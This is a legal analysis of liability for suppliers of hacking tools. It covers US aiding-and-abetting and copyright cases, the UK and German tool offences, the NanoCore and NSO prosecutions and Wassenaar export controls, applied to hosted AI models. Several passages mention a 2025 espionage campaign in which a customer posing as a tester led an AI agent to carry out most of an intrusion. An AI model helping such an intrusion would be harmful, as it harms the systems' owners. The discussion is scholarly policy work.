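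The labels had also relied on a 1998 safe harbor that protects internet providers that cut off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. They argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer this protection if providers could not be held liable anyway. Thomas replied that the provision adds defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's two routes to liability were too few. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could without liability sell a connection to a customer who explained that another company had just cut him off for years of piracy. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but answer that the same is true of the power company and the shop that sells network cables, and that no one could administer a rule that made such suppliers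 accomplices. They defend the result but concede that the majority distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent".

For about fifty years the lower courts had applied a looser test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Under the version that the appeals court for the western states used for online services, an operator was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was on its system and failed to take simple measures against it. Ochoa writes that the majority "seemingly rejected" the test of knowledge plus material contribution. In a brief filed before the decision, the law professor Bruce Boyden (2025) urged the Court to keep something close to that test, arguing that knowledge and substantial assistance are enough for liability in ordinary tort law.

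Vicarious liability still applies to anyone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even without knowing about it. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because Cox earned nothing extra from piracy, and the Supreme Court refused in June 2025 to review that part of the case (SCOTUSblog, *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*). A developer that charges customers by how much computing they use would find that argument harder to make. Outside copyright, however, vicarious liability mostly concerns employers and others who direct the wrongdoer's work.

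### Helping a wrongdoer

*Cox* concerns copyright infringement and does not govern hacking, which need not involve copying. The closer rule is aiding and abetting, which holds people liable for wrongs they deliberately help others commit. The Supreme Court ruled on aiding and abetting twice shortly before *Cox*, and both times it decided unanimously for the supplier.

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had recommended its posts to likely readers, and had removed too little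 of its content.

The Court accepted that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but found that they had not consciously and culpably participated in the attack. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their recommendation software matched all content to interested readers in the same way. The family complained mostly about what the companies had failed to do, and the Court knew of no duty requiring a communications service to drop customers after learning of their wrongdoing.

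The less help a supplier gives, the more it must know to be liable, and vice versa. The Court looked to a 1983 case cited in the statute, in which a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business was held liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She had not known of any plan to kill, but she had taken part in the business regularly and deliberately enough to be responsible for its foreseeable results.

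Mexico brought a similar claim against seven American gun manufacturers. US law bars most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with their products, with an exception for a manufacturer that knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico therefore had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

Justice Kagan (2025), in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, had little doubt that some dealers sold illegally to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it, but this was not enough to make the manufacturers accomplices. Accomplices usually help with specific crimes, and someone accused of helping with a whole category of crime must have done so pervasively and culpably. Failing to prevent a crime rarely makes someone an accomplice unless they had a separate duty to act. Routine business that occasionally assists a criminal is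 also unlikely to make someone an accomplice.

Mexico also pointed to designs that appealed to drug cartels, including a Colt pistol engraved with the face of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that the pistol might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

She contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. He was therefore buying at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but it still offered him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more.

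### A general model that some users turn to intrusion

Suppose a developer sells access to a general AI model to millions of people, knowing that a few thousand will try to break into computers with it. Under these cases, the developer is probably not an accomplice to the break-ins, because it sells the same service to everyone, most of the uses are lawful, and it knows only that some customers are criminals. A court that borrowed the Betamax test from copyright law would reach the same result. The test would probably protect even a model trained specially to write exploits, as long as security testers could use it to test systems with the owners' consent.

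The developer's own conduct could change this, for example if it advertised on a criminal forum or coached customers on attacking companies that had not hired them. The pharmacy case suggests that the same could be true if an extortion gang's usage grew to hundreds of times the normal level, the FBI warned the developer, and its sales staff then offered the gang a volume discount. Advertising that a model is good at finding flaws is much weaker evidence because, as with the Zapata pistol, the claim also attracts lawful customers, such as hospitals' security teams.

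Leaving out safeguards would not be enough to make a developer liable either, if courts treated the omission like Grokster's failure to filter. That would leave a gap in liability, because safeguards are the main thing stopping a criminal with a paid subscription from misusing a capable hosted model.

Negligence law might fill part of this gap. Mexico's suit against gun makers began mainly as a negligence case, and Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting only because Congress had shielded gun makers. AI developers have no comparable federal shield, so the ruling does not prevent a hacking victim from suing one for negligence. A legislature could also impose a duty to act, or lower the required mental state to what a developer "should have known", as some bills would.

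### When the supplier can see each use

One objection to applying the Betamax rule to AI is that the developer of a hosted model can read each request, refuse it and close the account, whereas Sony had no control over a video recorder once it was sold. Stevens relied on that lack of control. He noted that, on the evidence, Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale, and he distinguished earlier cases in which the defendant could control what the infringer did.

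Cox also had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, and it still won. But the Court stressed how little an internet provider can see. One connection may serve a whole household or coffee shop, and Cox could not tell which person had uploaded a song or directly control what anyone did online. Sotomayor would infer intent where a supplier is substantially certain that a particular person will commit a particular wrong and helps anyway, as when someone hands a gun to a person they know is about to shoot. In her view, Cox was not liable because it never knew who the infringers were.

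If a developer knew from its monitoring that one account was copying patient records out of a named hospital and drafting the ransom note, but kept the account open, Sotomayor's approach would probably support liability. The result under the majority's approach is less clear. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reads the decision as covering services of all kinds, so that knowing about infringement and doing nothing is never enough. Cotropia and Gibson think it leaves uncertainty about platforms that host content and receive notice of a specific infringement. Thomas's opinion describes a company that serves the general public knowing that "some" will infringe, so a lawyer could argue that knowledge about one identified customer is different.

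A hosted model is also harder to describe as passive than Twitter was, because it writes the exploit itself, while Twitter carried posts that ISIS had written. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the agent carried out most of the attack. White & Case's *The Cox effect* argues that even after *Cox*, a shopping site whose algorithms promote particular listings may have done enough for a court to infer intent. A model that proposes the next step of an intrusion without being asked seems at least as active. However, Kagan doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the usual terms could ever be aiding and abetting, and the pharmacy that lost its case had done much more than fill orders.

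Another problem with the objection is that a developer can read a request without understanding it. A penetration test differs from an intrusion because the system's owner has permitted it, and that permission does not appear in the request. A developer that believes a lie like the espionage group's does not know it is helping an intruder, even if it can read the whole conversation. The hosted developer's advantage over Sony is therefore fairly small until it catches someone misusing the model, and greatest afterward.

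A rule based on actual knowledge gives developers a reason not to monitor their customers, because the more a developer knows, the easier it is to accuse. In *Taamneh* it counted in the companies' favour that they had done little to screen posts before users uploaded them. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly corrects this by treating a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to patent inducement in 2011. It would cover a developer that switched off its monitoring once the alerts pointed to misuse, but it would be much harder to use against one that had decided from the start to keep no record of its customers' requests, to protect their privacy.

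## Criminal offences for making hacking tools, and the makers who were punished

Under the US cases, a supplier who knows that some customers are criminals is seldom their accomplice. Several European countries have gone further and made it a crime to supply hacking software with a guilty mind, even if no buyer ever uses it. Most of these offences follow the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001 and which many countries outside Europe have since joined.

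Article 6 of the Council of Europe's convention requires members to criminalise dealing in tools for four offences: breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging data, and seriously hindering a computer system. Parliament added section 3A to Britain's Computer Misuse Act in 2006, and Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. The British column below follows the official text, *Computer misuse offences*.

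| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for the offences; passwords | Any article, including any program or data | Programs whose purpose is to commit data espionage or interception; passwords |
| Dealings | Producing, selling, obtaining for use, importing, distributing, possessing | Making, adapting, supplying, offering, obtaining | Making, obtaining, selling, passing on, distributing |
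| Mental element | Intent that someone use the tool for an offence | The same intent or, for suppliers, belief that such use is likely | Intent to prepare an offence |
| Authorised testing | Express carve-out | No carve-out | No carve-out |
| Maximum prison term | Each country decides | Two years | Two years (one until 2015) |

The treaty's drafters argued at length over dual-use tools, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001). They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove this. They also rejected covering every tool and letting intent alone decide. They compromised on tools designed "primarily" for crime, a limit they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools. A prosecutor therefore has to prove both the tool's primary purpose and the person's criminal intent. The carve-out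 confirms that making or distributing a tool for a lawful purpose, such as authorised testing, is not an offence.

Parliament took roughly the approach the drafters had rejected. Section 3A has no design test, so it can apply to a general-purpose network utility as well as to a virus, and liability depends on the supplier's state of mind. Suppose a developer sells a password-guessing program to network administrators, and a customer's messages convince her that he probably wants to get into his former wife's email. If she sells him a copy, she commits the British offence, even though she would rather he didn't break into the account. Article 6 does not require a country to punish her, because she does not intend the crime.

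The German offence has a purpose test but no belief clause. Its mental element is still broader than it looks, because German law generally treats people as intending a result if they foresee it as possible and accept it. That includes some of what an American lawyer would call recklessness.

### How prosecutors and judges narrowed the offences

The Computer Crime Research Center reported in January 2008 that security testers were worried about the word "likely" in section 3A, which had not yet come into force. In a Lords debate in January 2025, the Earl of Erroll recalled that peers had also been "deeply unhappy" with the offence but accepted it because they had no other answer to freely available hacking tools. He said that, as a result, "there is no defence against being a good guy" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

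Guidance to prosecutors does some of the work that a defence would do. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* tells them that a supplier must have believed criminal use was likely, and that suspicion is not enough. They should look at what the program does and what thought the supplier gave to its users, for example whether it went to a vetted list of security professionals or onto an open website. Possession alone is no offence. The guidance also gives five questions for judging whether criminal use was likely:

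- whether someone developed the tool "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of computer crime;
- whether it is on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels;
- whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes;
- whether it has a substantial installation base;
- how the criminal use compares with the purpose the tool was meant for.

These questions protect Metasploit well but do much less for a program released last week, which has no installed base or record of legitimate use. A reader commenting on *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, made this point about the first version of the guidance, asking what would happen to the next Nmap, a network scanner that began as one programmer's free code. The first question is also muddled, because a tool with a sole purpose can't have a different primary one. The guidance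 also doesn't bind the police or judges. In *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020), the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants the Act reformed, complained that only a change in the law would give researchers the comfort they need.

The sentencing cases in the guidance do not help with dual-use tools, because the defendants carried out attacks themselves. Lewys Martin, whose guilty pleas included section 3A, had knocked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police offline. As a teenager, Adam Mudd wrote a program for overwhelming websites with traffic. He used it himself and sold it to others, who launched some 1.7 million attacks. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years to 21 months.

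Germany's offence alarmed toolmakers as soon as it took effect in August 2007. Stefan Esser removed from his website the exploit code he had published to demonstrate flaws in the web programming language PHP. The developer of KisMAC, a wireless network scanner, gave up the project. A computer magazine reported the government's own information security office for pointing the public to a password cracker, but prosecutors took no action.

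The head of a penetration-testing firm, an academic who taught computer security and a Linux user then took complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 a three-judge panel declined to hear them, finding that section 202c did not threaten the complainants. The judges held that a program does not have a criminal purpose merely because it is suitable for crime. Its author must have written or modified it with the intention that somebody use it for the listed offences, and that intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program's design or in sales and advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. Ordinary dual-use tools therefore fall outside the offence.

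The judges needed a second argument for real malware, which testers collect from criminals to see whether a client's defences will stop it. They reasoned that a tester working with the client's consent is not preparing an offence, since the access will be authorised. This protects a firm with a signed contract better than it protects someone who posts live malware for anyone to study. A refusal to hear a complaint also doesn't formally bind the criminal courts, though few prosecutors are likely to ignore it.

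Of the three texts, the German ruling is the best guide to drafting these offences. It keeps a purpose test but requires visible evidence of the purpose, so a developer can tell in advance what to avoid.

### A British defence that would leave out toolmakers

British ministers accept that the Act covers people it should not. Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers in December 2025, and in the King's Speech of May 2026 the government included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill. In *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign called this "a genuine turning point".

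Details that leaked a week later disappointed campaigners. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They could not check that the flaw was real, although system owners usually want proof before they act. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, in a sector with nearly 70,000 skilled workers. They would have to do the work personally, and the plans did not address whether an AI agent's scanning would count as theirs. The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

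On this account, the defence would not protect a person charged under section 3A, because supplying a tool isn't scanning. Someone who wrote a new exploit program would still depend on how prosecutors answered their five questions. The industry told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble convicting criminals.

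Germany's justice ministry also published a draft defence for researchers in November 2024. Under the draft, looking for a flaw in order to report it would not count as unauthorised access. The governing coalition collapsed before the bill could pass. The change would have helped toolmakers indirectly, because making a program for lawful research is not preparing an offence.

### Two programs sold on a hackers' forum

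The United States joined the Budapest Convention in 2006 but reserved the right not to criminalise tools made primarily for damaging data or disrupting systems. Federal law does ban devices that are primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, and in 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, a phone-spying app, pleaded guilty under that ban and paid a $500,000 fine. But it has no general offence of supplying hacking software, so prosecutors have usually had to show that the makers helped or conspired with the people who did the hacking.

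Two of the clearest examples concern remote-access programs, which let one person control another's computer from a distance. Company help desks use them every day, and criminals use versions that are hidden from the computer's owner.

Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program that could record keystrokes, collect passwords and switch on a webcam. He sold it for $25 on Hack Forums, a website popular with novice hackers. Huddleston said that it was meant for schools, parents and IT departments on small budgets, and told a reporter that he had disabled the copies of customers he caught misusing it. He could do that through Net Seal, a licensing system he had written and also ran for other developers on the forum. Net Seal handled distribution for one of them, Zachary Shames, a student whose keystroke recorder was sold to some 3,000 buyers and installed on 16,000 computers.

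In March 2017 the Daily Beast reported Huddleston's arrest under the headline "FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One", and some security researchers feared that makers of legitimate tools would be prosecuted next. That July he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. By then criminals had used NanoCore in attempts to infect more than 100,000 computers.

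Prosecutors had much more evidence against Colton Grubbs of Kentucky. He sold LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 people and called it a tool for system administrators. But he also advertised that it could be installed without the victim noticing, and that it could steal passwords, spy through the camera and microphone, and use infected machines to attack other targets. In forum posts and group chats, he answered customers' questions and helped people use it on computers they had no permission to enter. When he learned that the FBI was about to search his home, he hid equipment, and afterwards he moved bitcoin to keep it from being seized. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to gain unlawful access to computers, conspiracy to launder money, and removing property to prevent its seizure. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison and forfeited bitcoin worth more than $725,000.

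Grubbs's customer support is stronger evidence than his advertising. Advertising silent installation suggests what kind of buyer he wanted, but an authorised tester simulating an attack also needs software that the target won't notice. The support connects him to actual break-ins. He knew what particular customers were doing and helped them do it better, which makes his conduct more like the mail-order pharmacy's than the gun makers'.

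Huddleston's case is harder to judge. If he did cut off customers he caught, he acted as a responsible supplier would, but his ability to do so also showed how much he could see. His admission settled the case. Neither he nor Grubbs went to trial, so no jury weighed their innocent explanations against the evidence. Plea agreements are a poor guide to what would make a defendant liable if he admitted nothing.

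### The spyware maker that ran the attack

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that gives government customers almost complete access to a target's phone. In April and May 2019 attackers used the messaging service WhatsApp to send it to about 1,400 devices. They placed specially altered calls that worked even if the target did not answer. WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued NSO that October under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar California law.

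NSO first claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected this claim in 2021 (Insurance Journal, *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware*, 2021). NSO also argued that its customers chose the targets and operated the spyware, which would have made NSO a supplier rather than an intruder.

The evidence did not fit that description well. According to WhatsApp's court filings, which drew on testimony from NSO's own employees, a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. NSO had taken WhatsApp's program apart and built an altered version, which ran on what it called an installation server. That server sent messages through WhatsApp's computers that the ordinary app could not send. These messages installed Pegasus on the phone and retrieved information from it.

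In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on liability without a trial. NSO argued that it had been entitled to send messages through WhatsApp's servers like any other user. Hamilton held that NSO had exceeded whatever access it was allowed, and she treated its redesign of the attack after WhatsApp closed the earlier hole as evidence of intent. Because the relevant access was to WhatsApp's servers, the company could sue in its own right, and the owners of the 1,400 phones did not have to come forward.

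In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of its response and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October, Hamilton decided that the punitive damages were excessive (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She capped them at nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471, which reduced the total to $4,447,190. According to CyberScoop, she thought there had been too few cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". That reasoning favors whoever is first to commit a new kind of wrong, and it could also reduce the damages in an early case about an AI-run intrusion.

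Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which is probably the heavier penalty. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that NSO appealed and told the court the injunction could force it out of business. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) quotes her as finding no "strong showing" that NSO would succeed on liability.

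The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains that NSO is challenging the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction. Ten other organisations signed Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of WhatsApp. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, has argued for years that courts read the hacking statute too broadly. Its support suggests that even critics of the statute distinguish NSO's conduct from ordinary research.

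Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts that a Meta investigator had linked to the company. She refused in October because the evidence was not clear and convincing. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that WhatsApp had held back details of how it identified the accounts, fearing that spyware makers would learn to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar fear. AI developers will also have to choose between disclosing their detection methods and weakening their case if they have to prove in court how they traced an intrusion to a customer.

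### What separated these defendants from sellers of testing tools

The software's functions don't explain which makers were punished. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that imitates an intruder who is already inside a network, can record keystrokes, take screenshots and hide from antivirus programs. Ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years. Its maker, Fortra, screens its customers, and in 2023 Fortra and Microsoft, as plaintiffs, obtained a US court order to take down servers running the pirated copies. A rule based only on what a program can do would have had trouble distinguishing Fortra from Grubbs.

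The makers differ more clearly in how they dealt with users. Fortra sells to companies that test networks with permission and tries to exclude those without it. Grubbs coached people who had told him, in effect, that they had no permission. NSO had paying government customers and a stated purpose of fighting crime, but government permission does not replace the system owner's permission, and NSO's own server carried out the break-ins. Whether the tool was secret or public made little difference, since NanoCore was sold openly, as Cobalt Strike is.

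AI agents weaken even this distinction. Happe and colleagues compare building a penetration-testing agent to teaching a student, because the developer supplies general methods rather than an attack on a particular target. The German judges looked for the maker's purpose in a tool's code and in its sales and advertising. The code of such an agent reveals little about that purpose, and the developer controls the sales and advertising.

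NSO's position is closest to that of a developer that hosts an agent, because in both cases the customer names a target and the supplier's computers do much of the technical work. The important difference is intent. NSO built its server to get past WhatsApp's restrictions and knew WhatsApp had not agreed, whereas a developer deceived by a customer posing as a tester does not intend to enter any system without permission. That difference shrinks if the developer discovers the lie and keeps the agent running.

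Britain's belief clause also poses a problem for open-weight developers. Section 3A covers "data held in electronic form", which closely describes model weights, so publishing them is probably supplying an article. Any developer of a capable model must believe that somebody will use it to break into a computer. If "likely" refers to each copy, the chance of misuse is small and the developer is safe. If it refers to the release as a whole, misuse is close to certain, and a researcher who publishes a good defensive model could in theory go to prison for two years. The prosecutors' questions support the first reading, because a general model has mostly legitimate users, but Parliament didn't choose between them.

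## Export controls on intrusion software

Under the British and German offences, prosecutors have to prove what a supplier believed or intended. A supplier breaks export controls, however, just by sending a controlled item abroad without a licence, even if the recipient never misuses it.

Export controls already fitted security software badly in the 1990s, when US rules classed strong encryption as a munition. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, recall that Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under federal investigation for exporting munitions without a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method and its source code. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence,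 and he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority treated source code as speech, as the New York court later did in the DVD case. Unlike the DVD publisher, Bernstein won because the encryption rules let officials decide in advance whether he could publish, with no firm deadline and no judge to review a refusal. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the case left no binding precedent.

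### Spyware and the 2013 definition

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives in several countries showed that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to the governments that had just fallen. One product was FinFisher, which infected a target's computer or phone and let the police read what was on it. Anderson's joint submission with five rights groups, *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), cites these archives along with documents leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Its clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

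Campaigners pressed European governments to use export law against such sales. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France secured two additions to the Wassenaar control list in December 2013, one covering equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale and the other concerning intrusion software. The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 members at the time, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China or Israel. Members agree on the list by consensus, and each then applies it through its own law.

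The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives the agreed definition. A program counts as intrusion software only if it meets both of these conditions:

- its maker specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer;
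- it extracts data from a device, alters data on it, or changes the normal course of a running program so that the program will carry out instructions from outside.

The definition leaves out debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track or recover their equipment.

The members then chose not to control intrusion software itself. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export rules, told a hearing in January 2016 that this was partly because anyone with a mobile phone might be carrying such software unknowingly, and the members did not want to expose those people to perpetual liability (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017). Bratus and colleagues infer that another reason was researchers' need to send one another malware samples.

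The controls therefore cover systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical information such as instructions and designs. If a company sells spyware to a police force, the console from which officers infect and direct phones needs a licence, but the program installed on each phone does not.

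Critics objected first to the definition. Just Security published an early warning that the wording did not clearly separate FinFisher from ordinary tools such as automatic updaters. Bratus and colleagues gave the examples of Microsoft's Detours library, which redirects running programs so that engineers can patch and monitor them, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering how Windows ran. Both change a program's normal execution path, as an attacker's exploit does.

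They proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer without informed permission from its user or administrator. This would make authorization part of the definition, and it fits spyware much better. It would work less well as a general rule on hacking tools, because it would not cover a program that locks a hospital's files without copying them.

### An email to a colleague abroad

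The Commerce Department usually issues Wassenaar changes as final rules. This time officials worried that the control on development technology might harm American cyber defence, so in May 2015 they published a proposal and asked for comments.

The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada. It removed the usual exceptions, apart from some for US government work. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no fix yet exists.

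Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a previously unknown flaw in a phone's web browser. She writes an exploit that escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the calculator, a common, harmless way to prove that an attack works. She emails a colleague in Berlin an explanation of the flaw, the exploit code, and two pages of unpublished notes on making the exploit work reliably against the phone's defences.

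Bratus (2015), who taught computer security at Dartmouth College, reproduced and responded to the guidance that Commerce issued on the proposal. Under that guidance, the researcher could have sent Berlin both the exploit and the explanation of the flaw without a licence. The exploit needed none because it was intrusion software, which the members had chosen not to control. She would have needed a licence to send her notes on how to build it, because they were technology for developing intrusion software.

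She would also have needed a licence to give the same notes to a German student in her own laboratory, since US law treats disclosure to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. If she meant to publish the notes, she would not have needed a licence in either case. But manufacturers often require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements before examining a product. Bratus wrote that his group's work on electricity-grid devices would have been impossible without such agreements.

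It was also unclear whether the presumption of denial covered her notes. Commerce's answers suggested that officials were thinking of products that deliver exploits. Bratus replied that a detailed account of a new flaw is the knowledge that gives someone a zero-day capability. He added that a manufacturer who receives only the sample attack often issues a patch that blocks the sample but leaves the flaw.

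Commerce confirmed that the proposal contained no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the penetration-testing firm Core Security, gave Bratus the example of an American company whose foreign subsidiary wants to test 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters would have needed a licence to send the subsidiary the testing tool, and Arce expected a delay of days or weeks during which criminals could exploit the flaw.

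### The response to the proposal

Commerce received 264 comments, and Wolf told the hearing that they were "generally, all of them negative". In December 2015, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the president's national security adviser to ask for changes. The Washington Times (2015) counted 126 signatories, more than a quarter of the House.

The best-known event the controls disrupted was Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest due to take place in Japan that November, in which hackers win money by breaking into phones. The sponsor, Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, bought each winning technique on the spot and immediately gave the details to the phone's maker. HP withdrew. Jewel Timpe, an HP manager, explained that the company saw no quick way to get licences for transfers made in real time, Threatpost reported. HP had reportedly spent a million dollars on legal advice. Timpe would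 not confirm the figure, but the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, insisted that it was "not a joke".

HP was reacting to Japan's version of the controls, since the American one never took effect. Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's version much clearer, and HP still planned to sponsor the contest in Vancouver. So the same agreed text had different effects depending on how each country explained and administered it.

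American officials answered that they had never aimed to control research. Commerce's guidance was that nobody would need a licence "simply to conduct research or analyze code" if they transferred no controlled material. Wolf said the members had meant to cover commercial products from Hacking Team, FinFisher's maker Gamma, and the French exploit seller Vupen. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department conceded that the first draft "missed the mark" but noted that most other members had applied the control for over a year without apparent controversy.

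The reply did little to help the researcher in Boston. Security research consists largely of exchanging unpublished findings, so a rule that permits research but requires a license for exchanging them still interferes with it. HP's lawyers also could not rely on what the negotiators had meant, because the text did not mention the three companies.

Among the draft's opponents, Anderson and the rights groups asked Commerce to keep the controls but limit the one on development technology to transfers to governments or for military or police use. They also wanted broad permission for sales of penetration-testing products to private customers. These changes would have allowed most of HP's work while still covering Hacking Team.

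### The 2017 exclusions

Commerce could drop the presumption of denial on its own, but the control on technology came from the international list. On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would ask the other members to delete that control. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had led the House letter, said that the plain language could not be read to exempt important security products, according to Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control*. In December 2016 the other members refused to narrow the text.

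A year later the members agreed to amend it. Hinck describes three substantive changes. The members replaced the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control". They exempted software that delivers updates with the permission of a system's owner or operator. They also excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists new definitions of both.

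Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The Boston researcher could now send her notes to the phone's manufacturer, even under a confidentiality agreement. But the exclusion did not cover the ordinary exchange of unpublished work between researchers, so it did not apply to sending the notes to her friend in Berlin, who shares her interest in browsers but is not responsible for fixing the flaw.

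The members kept the broad definition of intrusion software. Hinck doubted that the changes would help makers of legitimate tools if their customers were doing neither of the two excluded activities.

### Who can receive what under License Exception ACE

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (October 2021), Commerce's second attempt, put the Wassenaar controls into US law and created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception lets suppliers send most controlled items to most places without applying for a licence. The rule took effect in March 2022, and Commerce issued a final version that May.

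A supplier first has to determine whether the item is controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the controls still exclude exploits, as well as technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Penetration-testing products that use encryption usually fall under the older encryption rules, which have their own licence exception.

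Whether the licence exception for *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* applies to a controlled item depends on where the item is going and who will receive it. The table simplifies the eCFR text of ACE as it stood in August 2026. It covers the intrusion-related items and leaves out the internet-monitoring equipment, for which ACE is narrower. "No" means that the supplier must apply for a licence or find another exception.

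| Destination | Government users | Private users |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed countries, such as Iran | No | No |
| Countries listed for national security concerns or arms embargoes, such as China and Russia | No | US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and medical institutions; others only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Countries listed only for weapons-proliferation concerns, such as Saudi Arabia and Israel | No, with narrow exceptions for police and national incident-response teams in some of them | Yes |
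| Other countries, such as Germany | Yes | Yes |

"Government user" includes state-run research institutions, utilities that a government wholly or partly owns, and individuals acting on a government's behalf. State-owned hospitals and banks stay in the favoured group.

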